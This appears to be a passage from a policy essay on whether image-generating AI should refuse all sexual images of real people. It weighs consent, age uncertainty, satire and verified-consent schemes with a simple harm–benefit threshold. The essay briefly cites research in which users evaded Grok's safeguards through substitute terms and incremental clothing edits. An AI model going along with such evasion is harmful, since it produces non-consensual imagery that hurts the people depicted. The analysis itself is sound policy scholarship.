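The passage that the Court quoted in the doctors' case balances the probability and severity of harm against the benefit of the conduct. The same balance takes one line of algebra for an image model. Let p be the probability that the depicted person has not consented. Let H be the harm of a non-consensual image, and B the benefit of a lawful one. Making the image causes an expected harm of pH and an expected benefit of (1 − p)B, so the model should refuse when

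pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + H).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the model should refuse even if 97 of every 100 such requests are honest.

| Harm compared with benefit | Refuse if the chance of no consent is above |
|---|---|
| H = B | 50% |
| H = 10B | 9.1% |
| H = 50B | 2.0% |
| H = 200B | 0.5% |

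A defender can support refusing every request without having a low opinion of users, most of whom may be honest. The reason for the policy is that wrongly granting a request does more harm than wrongly refusing one. Airlines search every passenger for the same reason, although hardly any carry a weapon.

The formula applies separately to each group of requests that the system can tell apart, because p can differ between groups. If p is below the threshold for one group, such as people who have proved that the photograph shows them, the formula favours allowing that group's requests. It therefore justifies refusing every request only if no such group exists or if the drawbacks of identifying one outweigh the benefits. The formula also assumes that a refused user goes without the image. If users turn to other tools instead, refusal prevents less harm and blocks less benefit.

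### Asking the user

Asking users whether the depicted person agreed is the simplest way to look for a low-risk group, but it achieves little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people request a nude version of a photograph and 800 of them don't have the person's consent. If 95% of those 800 claim to have it, and the 200 who do have it also say so, there are 960 claims of consent, of which 760 are false. Consent is therefore missing for 79% of the people who claim it, compared with 80% of everyone who made a request.

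Honest and dishonest answers use the same words, and anyone can type them. The question therefore removes only the requests of the forty people who wouldn't lie, and even they may learn to. Once users discover that one sentence produces the image, everyone will type it, and the figure will return to 80%.

With the same numbers and a threshold of 1/51, a check could let through at most four dishonest users alongside the 200 honest ones. It would have to turn away 796 of the 800 dishonest users without turning away a single honest one. If it did turn away some honest users, it could let even fewer dishonest ones through. Asking a question in a chat window plainly does not come near this, and error rates would have to be measured to tell whether any verification system does.

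The result also holds with a starting figure much lower than 80%. If only 10% of the 1,000 requests lacked consent, 95 dishonest users and 900 honest ones would claim to have it, and p would be 9.5%, still well above 2%.

A model could require more than a user's one-sentence claim of consent, such as messages in which the person depicted agreed, or answers to detailed questions. But a dishonest user can invent the answers and use AI tools to fabricate a screenshot of the messages. Other users can then copy whatever evidence the model accepts. Under a fixed rule, persuasion would not work, because the model would refuse whatever the user said about consent.

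The same problem affects a compromise that Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism, in which the decision-maker judges each case on its merits but gives some weight to the value of having a rule. A model following this approach would normally refuse but make an exception when the evidence was overwhelming. That might suit a careful judge who hears both parties, but the model gets its evidence only from the requester, who gains from making it look overwhelming.

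Users can still try to manipulate a system that has a fixed rule, for example by saying that the woman in the photograph is fictional or by avoiding the word "nude". *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of public conversations with Grok on X, found that abuse often proceeded through small edits to clothing, pose or exposure. It also cites an audit of 43 incidents in which users had adopted substitute terms to get past the safeguards. These tricks all concern what the picture shows, which the system can examine, but it has no way to check whether the woman agreed.

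A company can test whether it is following a flat rule by generating thousands of images and counting the sexual ones that show real people. If the rule forbade only non-consensual images, the company would also need to know whether each person had consented.

A predictable rule also benefits users, who know in advance what the product won't do and don't have to guess which explanation would get a request approved. Schauer considers predictability an "often overstated" virtue of rules, and the benefit here is modest. It also depends on what the company counts as "sexual". A user who wants a swimwear advertisement may find a flat rule no easier to predict than a flexible one.

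### What the images do to people

Everything so far assumes that H is much larger than B. The evidence for that comes mainly from victims. Before the current generation of image models, McGlynn and colleagues (2021) interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which covers creating or distributing nude or sexual images without consent. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, the harm went beyond immediate distress to include isolation, a rupture in social life and a sense of existential threat.

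*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews more than a hundred sources on AI-made intimate images and the technologies behind them. It reports psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and describes victims who withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. The harm falls mostly on women and girls. In 2024, the American Sunlight Project found tens of thousands of such images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. The paper adds that the crude, often unconvincing face-swaps of the 2010s still did serious harm. If so, labelling an image as fake would not remove most of the damage.

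Interviews like these can show how bad the harm gets, but not how often a non-consensual image leads to it. They also reveal little about images that stay private, because people can only describe the effects of a picture they know about. On most views, a user who makes a nude image of a colleague and deletes it the same evening has wronged her, but she may never suffer any of the effects the interviewees described.

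That affects H, which has to be an average over every non-consensual image the model would make. Private images lower the average, though perhaps not by much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten images stay private and cause no harm, while the tenth gets out and does harm equal to 500 times the benefit of a lawful image. H is then still 50 times B. An image can also do harm before anyone publishes it. Ding and colleagues include threats to create or distribute intimate images for financial gain, and such a threat is much more frightening when the image already exists.

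Public opinion bears on whether private creation is wrong in itself. Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed creating such images and opposed sharing them even more. According to Fontana and colleagues, opposition was strongest for images of sexual acts, and attitudes varied with the respondent's gender, views on sexual consent and relationship to the creator.

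The survey helps defenders of the rule answer the argument that an image harms nobody until somebody shares it. Most people apparently don't want the image to exist at all. That view fits English law, which makes creating an intimate image an offence, better than US federal law, which applies only once the image is distributed. But attitudes to an imagined case don't measure harm, and the respondents were judging images made without consent, so their answers are no evidence that the public wants companies to refuse images that everybody involved has agreed to.

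### Why the mistake is hard to undo

A wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongly made image. The refusal leaves everyone as they were before the request, and the user can complain and the company can later change its policy. Once the user has the image, anyone can copy it, and neither the company nor the woman it shows can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

The usual remedy is to ask a platform to remove the image, but platforms have a poor record of doing so. Qiwei and colleagues (2024) tested X's reporting system by reporting non-consensual sexual content. According to Fontana and colleagues, X removed none of it within three weeks of these reports, but removed content quickly after copyright complaints. The audit predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline, so removal may work better now. However, Qiwei and colleagues (2026) still found that platforms' reporting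 processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective.

Even when a picture is removed quickly, people have already seen it. On X, where Grok answers in public threads, there may be no time to act before the picture is public. Fontana and colleagues observe that people who made intimate images used to have to find a tool, get a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. Grok generates and posts the picture in one step.

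Irreversibility is partly a reason to set H high, and defenders should not count it twice. It also separately supports caution, because a company that refuses now can start allowing some images later, once it knows more about misuse or has a better check, but it could not recall images its model had already produced.

### Age and the photograph

A minor's consent is not valid, so a model would need strong evidence that the person depicted is an adult and has agreed. A face is poor evidence of age near the legal line, because many seventeen-year-olds look older than many nineteen-year-olds. Make-up, lighting and photo filters add to the uncertainty, and a user who knows that the person is seventeen has a reason to choose a photograph in which she looks older.

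The same algebra gives a stricter threshold here. Let q be the probability that she is a minor, and C the harm of a sexual image of a child. Even if the model were certain that she had agreed, it should refuse when q exceeds B/(B + C). If C is 1,000 times B, again only as an illustration, the threshold is about one in a thousand. The age checks for OpenAI's shelved adult mode fell far short of that accuracy, although a company knows far more about its own users than about a stranger in an uploaded picture.

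A user's promise is no better evidence of age than of consent, and even an honest user may not know how old the person pictured is. Identity documents don't settle the question either, because they show a person's age today rather than her age when the photograph was taken. A woman of thirty could prove her identity, agree to everything, and then upload a photograph of herself at sixteen, in which case the edited picture would show a child.

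Uncertainty about age is a strong reason to refuse sexual images of anyone who might be a teenager, but it does not justify refusing images of adults who are clearly older, such as a man of sixty. A company worried only about age could refuse images of anyone who looks close to eighteen and allow the rest, much as shops ask for identification from anyone who looks under twenty-five. To justify refusing images of older adults as well, defenders of the rule have to return to the argument about consent.

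### What checking would do to her

A company could try to verify consent by identifying the woman in the photograph, contacting her and recording her answer. If she never agreed to anything, this is itself an intrusion. The company would be running facial recognition on someone who may never have used its product, then writing to tell her that an unnamed person wants to see her undressed. In the example above, four out of five of those messages would go to a woman who had not consented.

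If the woman depicted did agree, the company would hold a record linking her name, face and identity document to a request for sexual imagery. A leak of such records could hurt her even if nobody published the picture. A company that refuses every request does not need to collect this information.

This objection is strongest when a user starts the process and the company then looks for the person depicted. It is much weaker when she registers with the service herself and chooses what to allow. She still has to hand over sensitive data, but she decides whether to do so.

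### Can harm and benefit share a scale?

The threshold compares a person's humiliation with someone else's enjoyment of a picture. A critic may object that the two have no common unit, and that the fifty-to-one ratio is a moral opinion stated as a number.

The formula partly answers this objection because it needs only a rough comparison, not units. In the example where 79% of the claims of consent are false, allowing the images makes sense only if a lawful image does nearly four times as much good as a non-consensual one does harm. Hardly anyone believes that, and they can reject it without measuring anything. A company that allows images when one request in ten lacks consent is acting as though the harm of a non-consensual image were no more than nine times the benefit of a lawful one, even if nobody there has made the comparison.

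Another reply doesn't weigh the harm and the benefit on a common scale. The person depicted gains nothing from the image and had no part in the decision, so on this view no number of satisfied users could make up for the harm. A defender who thinks in terms of rights would drop the benefit to users (B) and ask how large a risk of violation one person may impose on another. The answer can't be zero, because every photo editor and every camera carries some risk. This version therefore needs a threshold too, though one that doesn't rise when more users want the images.

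A woman who wants an erotic picture of herself can argue that she too has a right at stake, not just a benefit, because the picture concerns her own body and how she chooses to show it. A defender of the rule who refuses to trade the victim's rights against other people's pleasure has to explain why this woman's claim counts for less. The best available answer is that the company doesn't take away her right to have such a picture by declining to make it, and that declining is less serious than making one of somebody who never agreed.

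The objection remains strong when p is low. In the earlier case, 10% of requests lack consent, and asking the user lowers the figure to 9.5%. If H is fifty times B, the model should refuse these requests. If H is ten times B, the threshold is 9.1%, just below 9.5%, so the model should still refuse. If H is five times B, the threshold is 16.7%, and the model should accept them. Within this range, the decision depends on the ratio of H to B, which no study has measured, and defenders of categorical refusal have to justify the ratio they choose on moral grounds.

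## The case for letting lawful images through

The threshold formula uses a single term, B, for everything that a refusal takes away. Supporters of case-by-case assessment think this hides what is at stake, because the refused users include couples, adult performers, people who want a picture of their own body, and cartoonists. They also object that the rule ignores whether the person shown agreed, even though the lack of agreement is what makes non-consensual imagery wrong.

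### When her answer makes no difference

Campaigners for tougher laws on deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic pictures or videos of real people, often base their case on consent. As the UK government drafted legislation in February 2025, an article in the New Statesman (2025) argued that if a woman has not consented to her likeness being used this way, that should be enough to make it a crime. The Harvard law professor Noah Feldman takes a similar view in *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault* (2026), though he starts from free speech. He wants AI-generated images to have the same protection as other expression, except when they misappropriate somebody's likeness: "Your image is your property."

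Both arguments also support letting a woman agree to a sexual image of herself. If her image is her property, she can lend it as well as withhold it. The Oxford philosopher Kirkpatrick (2026) concludes in *Deepfakes at face value* that a person can authorise a deepfake of herself even if its circulation would harm her, just as she can let someone use her belongings to her own detriment. Categorical refusal blocks the image whether or not she consents.

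Defenders of the rule reply that the company takes nothing from her by declining to help. Even if that is true, the rule protects other women and does nothing for her.

Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, doubts that consent can matter this much. Räsänen imagines two fake videos of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, both made and shared without her permission. One is pornographic and the other shows her eating an apple. Most people judge the first to be much worse, and lack of consent can't explain the difference, so something about sex must. Yet people who accept OnlyFans, a site where performers sell sexual content to subscribers, often say that sex is nothing special. Räsänen concludes that they cannot consistently accept OnlyFans and condemn pornographic deepfakes as worse than other deepfakes. They could reply that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy,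 but Räsänen thinks this makes sex special again, and selling it online would then violate whatever is special about it.

That last step is doubtful. Sex can be special because it matters so much who decides about it, even when it is neither private nor romantic. On this view, a performer who sells sexual pictures of herself and a woman who forbids anyone to make them of her are exercising the same control. If so, both faking a sexual image and refusing to make one become more serious. A fake video of someone having sex is worse than a fake video of them eating an apple, and refusing to make a consensual sexual image is also worse than refusing to make a consensual image of someone eating an apple.

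### Adults who agree

A performer on OnlyFans who could generate pictures of herself would spend less on shoots, and could sell images of scenes she would rather not act out. Performers are also obvious targets for theft. In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the Georgetown computer scientist Elissa Redmiles describes research with people who sell sexual content. Some regarded the resharing or editing of their work as commercial theft, while others also experienced it as a sexual violation. Performers therefore have a strong interest in a system that can distinguish permitted uses of their images from unauthorized ones.

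A performer's occupation does not imply permission for a model to depict them. Kirkpatrick imagines a deepfake that reproduces, frame by frame, a scene the actor performed and released. It reveals nothing new, but he thinks it still wrongs the actor, much as forging someone's signature on a cheque wrongs them even if they owed exactly that sum.

Artists have long worked with their models' permission, and different audiences can see the same picture very differently. Marilyn Monroe posed nude for a calendar that two US states banned. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, cites a philosopher's observation that the photograph was not pornography when it appeared in *Life* magazine but would have been in *Hustler*. A photographer today may have a model's signed release and want only to change the background of a similar picture, but a filter that detects nudity can't take into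 account the release or where the picture is published. Couples who make pictures for each other probably lose less from any one refusal, since they can take a photograph instead.

Redmiles and her colleagues also interviewed 28 people from online communities that make sexual content with AI. Three described making non-consensual intimate images (NCII), and several others had turned down requests for them. The interviews are weak evidence of how many requests to an image model involve people who haven't consented, because people have reasons to conceal abuse and some of the other 25 may have made only pictures of invented people.

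The moderators' comments are more useful. Members wanted an uncensored place for sexual expression and sometimes resented rules, but moderators could justify a ban on nonconsensual intimate imagery by pointing to the host platform's terms of service and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Breaking the ban could get the whole community shut down. A platform that banned every sexual image would remove that incentive to comply, because the community would already be in breach whatever its members made.

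### People depicting themselves

Categorical refusal is hardest to defend when the user is the person in the photograph, because no one else's consent is needed. In January 2023, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the removal of two Instagram posts by a transgender and non-binary couple. The couple had photographed themselves bare-chested with their nipples covered, and had written about one partner's upcoming chest surgery. Meta had removed the posts under its rule on sexual solicitation. These were ordinary photographs, not AI-generated images, but an image model that refuses requests based on exposed skin could wrongly refuse similar pictures.

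Someone considering chest surgery may want to see a realistic picture of their own chest afterwards. A woman who has lost a breast to cancer may want an erotic picture of herself as she is now, scar included, without undressing for a photographer. A man who has used a wheelchair since an accident may rarely see a body like his treated as desirable. A refusal can feel to these users like a judgment on their bodies, even though the rule covers sexual images of all real people.

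Kirkpatrick notes that people who have lost their speech to illnesses such as ALS can have their own voices artificially regenerated, a non-sexual example of how consensual synthetic media can help people with disabilities. An image of one's own body could have similar personal value, though it could also do harm if the model routinely slimmed waists and smoothed skin. A company can correct that fault without banning the images.

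A user can falsely claim to be the person in a photograph as easily as they can falsely claim that she consented. The wording of a request does not distinguish a woman exploring her own appearance from a man who has copied her photograph. A provider that assesses requests case by case can recognise that her interest is legitimate, but it cannot tell her apart from other users without some check that the face is hers.

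### A few companies setting one rule

A private company does not break free-speech law by refusing to make a picture. But if a few companies serve most users and all refuse the same lawful image, they effectively ban it for those users without any legislature passing the ban or any court reviewing it. The EU, by contrast, had to defend its own prohibition as closely tailored.

An essay published by FIPA, a Canadian association concerned with privacy and freedom of information, makes a broader argument. It defends the social value of sexual fantasy, including fantasies that seem deviant, and argues that a fake video is not self-evidently sexual violence, even if it distresses the person shown. Because this argument would also protect many non-consensual images, consenting adults have a stronger case without it.

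Any argument that relies only on an image being lawful has the same problem. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) identifies substantial obstacles in US doctrine to restricting AI-generated sexual images, even those that show a real person. In its account, such an image does not assert that the person did what it shows, nor does it expose private material obtained from her. If courts accept this, US law will permit many pictures whose subjects never agreed to them. Renée DiResta, who hosts the Lawfare podcast, asks where this leaves the person depicted when the debate concerns the expressive interests of the user and the company. A provider would have a good answer if it required that person's consent, but not if it let every lawful image through.

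Redmiles wants rules aimed specifically at NCII. She says very broad company bans sometimes push everything "to the corners of the internet", where there is least control over it. She also mentions activists who mass-reported sex workers' content to get it taken down. Sex workers' organisations had made a related complaint about FOSTA, a 2018 US law that exposed websites to liability for promoting prostitution. When Congress passed the law, Craigslist closed its personal ads, including those that had nothing to do with prostitution.

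The comparison with censorship is imperfect because a refused couple can probably get their picture elsewhere. The large providers' written rules differ, and open-weight models are available to anyone who can run them. Redmiles found that the communities she studied teach newcomers how to run the models, and one participant with no interest in sexual content had joined because the technical help was so good. But the couple may have to turn to a community where some members also take requests for non-consensual images.

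### Images that nobody else sees

In 2020, the philosopher Carl Öhman described what he called the pervert's dilemma. As the philosopher John Danaher explains it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), people generally think an ordinary sexual fantasy about someone is permissible but object when somebody turns the same fantasy into a deepfake. Öhman argues that it is not obvious why giving the fantasy a material form should matter morally.

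He makes the puzzle harder by stipulating that the woman can never find out about the video and that nobody can ever distribute it, and Kirkpatrick repeats both conditions. Her reputation, job and peace of mind are therefore safe, so either the video is as innocent as the fantasy or something other than harm makes it wrong.

One reply is that no real file comes with these guarantees. The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* points out that nobody can share what they have imagined, whereas pictures posted online spread easily. This gives image providers a good reason to treat images differently from fantasies, since they cannot control what users do with their files. But on this argument a private image is wrong only because it might spread, and Öhman asked about an image that carries no such risk.

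Öhman's own answer is that a single hidden video may be no worse than a fantasy, but that deepfake pornography as a practice is part of a system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts much of this but thinks it misses the wrong done to the individual. He suspects that if the victim were a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still say the video wronged him.

Benn argues that it is wrong to make a pornographic picture of someone without her consent. In her account, a picture can be "of" someone because it looks like her or because its maker started from a photograph of her. Benn rejects privacy as the explanation for the wrong, because a fake made from a public photograph reveals nothing about the woman's actual private life. Such a fake only simulates a violation of privacy, but the woman still has a claim against its maker.

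Kirkpatrick argues that private deepfakes are wrong because they violate a person's authority over her own identity. Someone who draws or imagines a person is interpreting her, whereas deepfake software processes data from her face to produce a performance she never authorised. This lets him condemn the hidden deepfake without condemning fantasies or caricatures. Oddly, it also means that he would treat a drawing differently from a deepfake even if the two looked exactly alike. He admits to "a genuine intuition stalemate" and offers his account to people who already think that private deepfakes are wrong. Story and Jenkins (2023), whom he quotes, find it "not obvious" that someone who makes such a video and keeps it private does anything inherently wrong.

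*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured people's opposition to the mere creation of deepfakes of themselves. That opposition supports Benn and Kirkpatrick up to a point, but respondents who picture such a video already know about it, and Öhman's conditions exclude that knowledge.

The number of harmless requests that categorical refusal blocks depends heavily on whether making an image without consent is itself a wrong. In the earlier invented example, 800 of 1,000 requests lack consent, and nine in ten of the resulting images stay private. If making the image is itself a wrong, the rule mistakenly blocks 200 requests. If an image kept private wrongs nobody, 720 of the other 800 requests are harmless too, and the rule blocks 920 harmless requests to stop 80 harmful ones.

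In the first case, allowing everything would make sense only if the average non-consensual image did less than a quarter as much harm as a lawful image does good. In the second, the threshold rises to 11.5 times as much harm for each image that gets out. That calculation values a man's enjoyment of a secret nude of his colleague as highly as a couple's enjoyment of their own picture. If his enjoyment counts for nothing, the threshold falls to 2.5. Few people would put the harm of a circulating fake nude that low, so refusal can still be the better policy, but it sacrifices much more than its defenders usually admit.

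### Satire without permission

Satirists cannot argue from consent, because powerful people rarely agree to be ridiculed. They argue instead that the subject's refusal should not count. This fits awkwardly with the case for couples and performers, which relies on consent, so a provider that accepted both arguments would need two separate exceptions.

The animated series *South Park* opened its 27th season in July 2025 by attacking Donald Trump for his eagerness to sue and its own parent company, Paramount, for settling quickly. According to Fortune (2025), the episode put Trump in bed with Satan and included a deepfake video of him nude. He crawls through a desert in the video, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *White House lashes out at 'South Park' Trump parody*. A White House spokesperson dismissed the programme as irrelevant and desperate for attention. The creators then put the full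 video, a mock public service announcement, on a companion website, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *'South Park' mocks Trump naked with Satan, White House labels episode ‘desperate’*.

Obscene ridicule of rulers goes back centuries. In 1792, the British caricaturist James Gillray drew only the feet of the Duke and Duchess of York, positioned to make clear that the couple were having sex. French pamphleteers attacked Marie Antoinette with pornographic stories and pictures. The US Supreme Court protected this kind of mockery in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a case about a parody advertisement in which a famous preacher described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The Court held that a public figure could not recover damages for the distress caused by such a parody unless it contained a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. No reasonable reader would have taken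 this one as fact.

Nudity suits political satire because it takes away the dignity of office. An image model that refuses to depict it limits cartoonists to milder jokes. These limits matter most to people who can't draw and have no studio to help them.

The *South Park* episode contains both a cartoon Trump and a realistic deepfake of him, and several of the proposed rules would treat the two differently. Kirkpatrick gives an animator's crude, embarrassing caricature of a politician as an example of something that wrongs nobody, but the deepfake seems to use Trump's face in just the way he condemns. The EU prohibition doesn't cover cartoonish bodies but probably covers a credible nude showing intimate parts. The realism adds something, since part of the joke is that the deepfake imitates an official broadcast. But the cartoon scenes made much the same attack, so a rule that allowed only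 unrealistic satire would have removed one good joke and left most of the episode intact.

### Telling satire from abuse

Unlike the other exceptions, satire can be judged partly from the picture itself. A system can often recognise a famous politician, and it can control whether the result looks like a photograph. A user may also say where the picture will appear. Each of these cues could support allowing an image, but each has serious weaknesses.

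Recognisability is a poor guide because well-known women are already frequent targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. That total includes old search results whose content may have been removed or never existed. But they found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages with a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait.

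An exception for recognisable politicians would have covered the pornographic videos of Meloni, for which she sought €100,000 in damages. It would also give people who make such material an excuse. Although meant to protect political debate, the exception could drive some people out of it. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, in which 22% of women in politics affected by digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether.

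An unrealistic style is harder to fake, because the model itself produces it. A user can still take the finished cartoon to another tool and ask for a photographic version. Even if nobody converts it, a cartoon can humiliate the person it shows. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, notes a growing body of scholarship holding that deceiving viewers is not the central harm. Redmiles takes cartoons seriously for this reason. She surveys people about how they would feel if a stranger made a video showing them as a cartoon having sex, and she interviews organisations that support victims about cases involving cartoons.

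A user's claim that an image is for publication is the weakest of the three. Anyone can write that a picture is for a magazine or set up a page and call it satire. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* cites research showing that some people who make sexual deepfakes already describe them as a joke. A provider could accept only established publishers, but that would favour Trey Parker and Matt Stone, the creators of *South Park*, who had a $1.5 billion deal with Paramount, over a student with a blog. Parker and Stone can make their own deepfakes without a consumer image model.

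A model could instead check whether the sexual element comments on something the politician did, but the next *South Park* episode shows that this would be hard to judge. It depicted Kristi Noem, then US homeland security secretary, shooting puppies, a reference to her account of killing the family dog. It also had beauticians following her around to put her face back on. Noem complained that mocking women for their looks was "so easy" (Fortune, 2025). The puppies are plainly about her conduct, but the face could be a comment on political image-making, mockery of a woman's appearance, or both. A strict version of the test might also exclude the naked Trump, because his nudity doesn't comment on any particular act.

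The most workable exception would probably depend on what the picture shows rather than the user's purpose. A provider could allow plainly unrealistic nude caricatures of senior office-holders, but refuse realistic nudes and sexual acts. This rule would allow much traditional caricature, although a picture of Trump in bed with Satan would be borderline. It would also allow a demeaning nude cartoon of Meloni, which a woman deciding whether to run for office could reasonably object to.

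## The case for an exception with verified consent

Couples, performers and people who want pictures of themselves can all get the depicted person's agreement, which a satirist usually can't. A verified-consent exception would serve them by letting the provider keep refusal as its default and allow a sexual image only after it has identified the person shown and recorded their agreement through a checked process. If the check works, it identifies the low-risk group that the threshold formula would allow.

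AlgorithmWatch asked for something close to this while the EU was still negotiating its ban. The group's April position paper, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), proposed requiring any app or general-purpose model that edits images, video or audio to obtain the consent of the real people it depicts, except in art and satire. The requirement would cover non-sexual edits too, so a user would need a colleague's consent to add a party hat to her photo. The ban the EU adopted covers only intimate material and child sexual abuse material.

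Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that apps for sexualizing real people usually don't verify consent, but they don't propose identity checks or say whether a provider should use documents, face matching or a message to the person shown. In their summary, they call the measure a "consent request". A provider could meet that with a checkbox for the user, which would add almost no protection. The measure would be effective only if the person shown had to answer the request herself.

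### Checking a request, step by step

A US court order against Aylo, which runs Pornhub and more than 100 other sites, contains a detailed consent procedure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Utah had accused Aylo of distributing tens of thousands of videos and photos that showed child abuse or people who had not consented. Aylo settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge approved the deal, according to MLex's *US judge approves FTC, Utah settlement with Aylo* (2025). The terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) govern uploads to Aylo's sites, but an image-model provider could adapt most of them.

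The provider first has to establish who the woman in the picture is. Using face recognition to find her would be intrusive, so a sensible process starts with her opening an account, showing an identity document and letting the provider photograph her face. The order similarly requires at least part of the proof to come from the person shown rather than the uploader. A determined impostor could still use a stolen document or recruit another woman to enrol under the victim's name.

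Software then compares the document, the live face and the photograph the user wants to edit. It can wrongly reject the woman in the photograph or accept an impostor. US government tests found that most face recognition algorithms misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin more often than others, according to Biometric Update's *IDnow reduces bias in facial recognition with EU-funded MAMMOth project*. Women are also the main targets of NCII. An impostor with a few pictures of the victim may be able to generate a moving image of the victim's face and show it to the camera. Banks already deal with such attacks, and Romero-Moreno argues in *The enforced technical mandate* that deepfake fraud in finance has outpaced regulation.

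The order requires that everyone shown was at least eighteen when the content was made. If the date is unknown, Aylo may use the upload date instead, so an undated video of a seventeen-year-old could pass if someone uploaded it after she turned eighteen. An image provider has the same problem with old photographs, but unlike a video site, it can refuse uploaded pictures and work only from photographs it takes during the check. This also makes the face match easier.

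Next, the provider records what she agrees to. Under the order, she must consent in writing or electronically to the sexual conduct and to the production and publication of "the particular piece of Content". That is straightforward for an existing video, but with an image model she has to agree before there is anything to look at, and a description such as "nude, on a beach" fits thousands of pictures, some of which she would hate. The provider could ask her twice, once before generating the image and again before releasing it to anyone else. A general permission for "images of me" would be easier to manage, but it would cover images she didn't have in mind and would not meet the EU's requirement of consent to the specific image.

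Even a specific, signed agreement can be worthless. Michael Pratt, who ran the website GirlsDoPorn, recruited hundreds of young women, most aged 18 to 21, and had others tell them that their videos would never appear online. He then published the videos and promoted them on Pornhub. Some women finished filming under threats of lawsuits or exposure, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (*GirlsDoPorn Owner Michael Pratt Sentenced to 27 Years for Sex Trafficking*). The contracts the women signed left out the names of the websites, the U.S. Department of Justice explained when Pratt pleaded guilty. A check of identity, age and signature could have passed every one of these videos. Similarly, an abusive partner who wants a picture could stand beside a woman, off camera, while she completes each step.

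Enrolment also creates an account that someone else can use, since partners often know each other's passcodes. The digital-rights campaigner Thomas Lohninger has raised a similar concern about the EU's planned digital identity wallets. According to Biometric Update, he warned that people may have to prove they were not in control of their own phones when someone signed a contract in their name. A new face check for every image would help, but it would also annoy the people the exception is meant for.

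Under the order, by contrast, once Aylo has verified someone's age and consent for one video, it need not do so again for other videos from the same uploader. A woman who agreed to one video in March could therefore find that her boyfriend had uploaded another in June, after they separated. Aylo must send her a link to the video and to a removal form within 24 hours of publication, but strangers may have watched it by then. An image provider should not copy this exemption, because a generator can make a hundred new pictures under one old permission.

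Finally, she may change her mind. Under the order, people can withdraw consent without an account. If she gives a working email address and the link, Aylo must take the video down immediately. Once it has confirmed her identity, it must also digitally fingerprint the video so that its systems can recognise copies, and ask search engines to drop the pages. This protection is weakest against copies. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) that users had downloaded GirlsDoPorn videos and posted them again, and that dozens were still on Pornhub in September 2021, almost two years after Aylo removed the official channels. An image model gives its user a file from the start, so if she withdraws consent, the provider can stop making new pictures of her but can't get the old ones back.

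### Schemes that already exist

The oldest of these schemes is American and checks only age and identity. Section 2257 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1988, requires producers of sexually explicit images to examine each performer's identity document, record her name, date of birth and any aliases, and label every copy with the location of the records. A first offence carries up to five years in prison. The section covers computer-manipulated images "of an actual human being", although its language about performers and "actual" sexual conduct doesn't fit generated images well. It doesn't require producers to verify consent, so a producer who forced a woman to perform could still comply by checking her passport and keeping the required records.

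Producers did not always keep the records. According to the FTC's complaint, Aylo asked roughly 3,800 studios and other partners for them in January 2021. More than 700 could not produce the records for thousands of videos, some of which had been online for years.

A federal appeals court has also ruled partly against the record-keeping duties. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America*, Judge Chagares (2020) held for the court that the duties violated the successful plaintiffs' free-speech rights. Congress had wanted to protect children, but the plaintiffs had to keep records even for performers of thirty or over, whom the government conceded nobody could mistake for children. The court left the law standing for others, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court. A company that checks documents voluntarily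 doesn't face this obstacle. A legislature that required such checks to establish consent could at least answer the point about age, because people over thirty can be victims of NCII too.

In 2015 a man posted an intimate video of his former girlfriend on several sites owned by Aylo, then called MindGeek. The company did not ask her and relied entirely on his statement that she had consented, according to IT Business. A user who types "she agreed" into an image model is making the same kind of unverified claim. The case led to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Aylo (formerly MindGeek)'s Compliance with PIPEDA* (2024), which concluded that the company had broken Canadian privacy law. The Office later went to the Federal Court because the commissioner believed Aylo had still not adequately addressed the problem.

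Payment companies have made sites do more than that. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required adult sites that use its network to document the age and identity of everyone depicted and of the uploader, obtain documented consent, and review content before publication. Sites must also resolve complaints within seven working days. Visa's rules are very similar, according to Melon Farmers (2023). But the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, interpreted Mastercard's rules as requiring the platform to check who the uploader is, and the uploader to verify the age and consent of the people shown (*FSC Guidance on the New MasterCard Regs*). On that reading, a site may hold more paperwork than Aylo did in 2015 and still not have heard from the woman shown.

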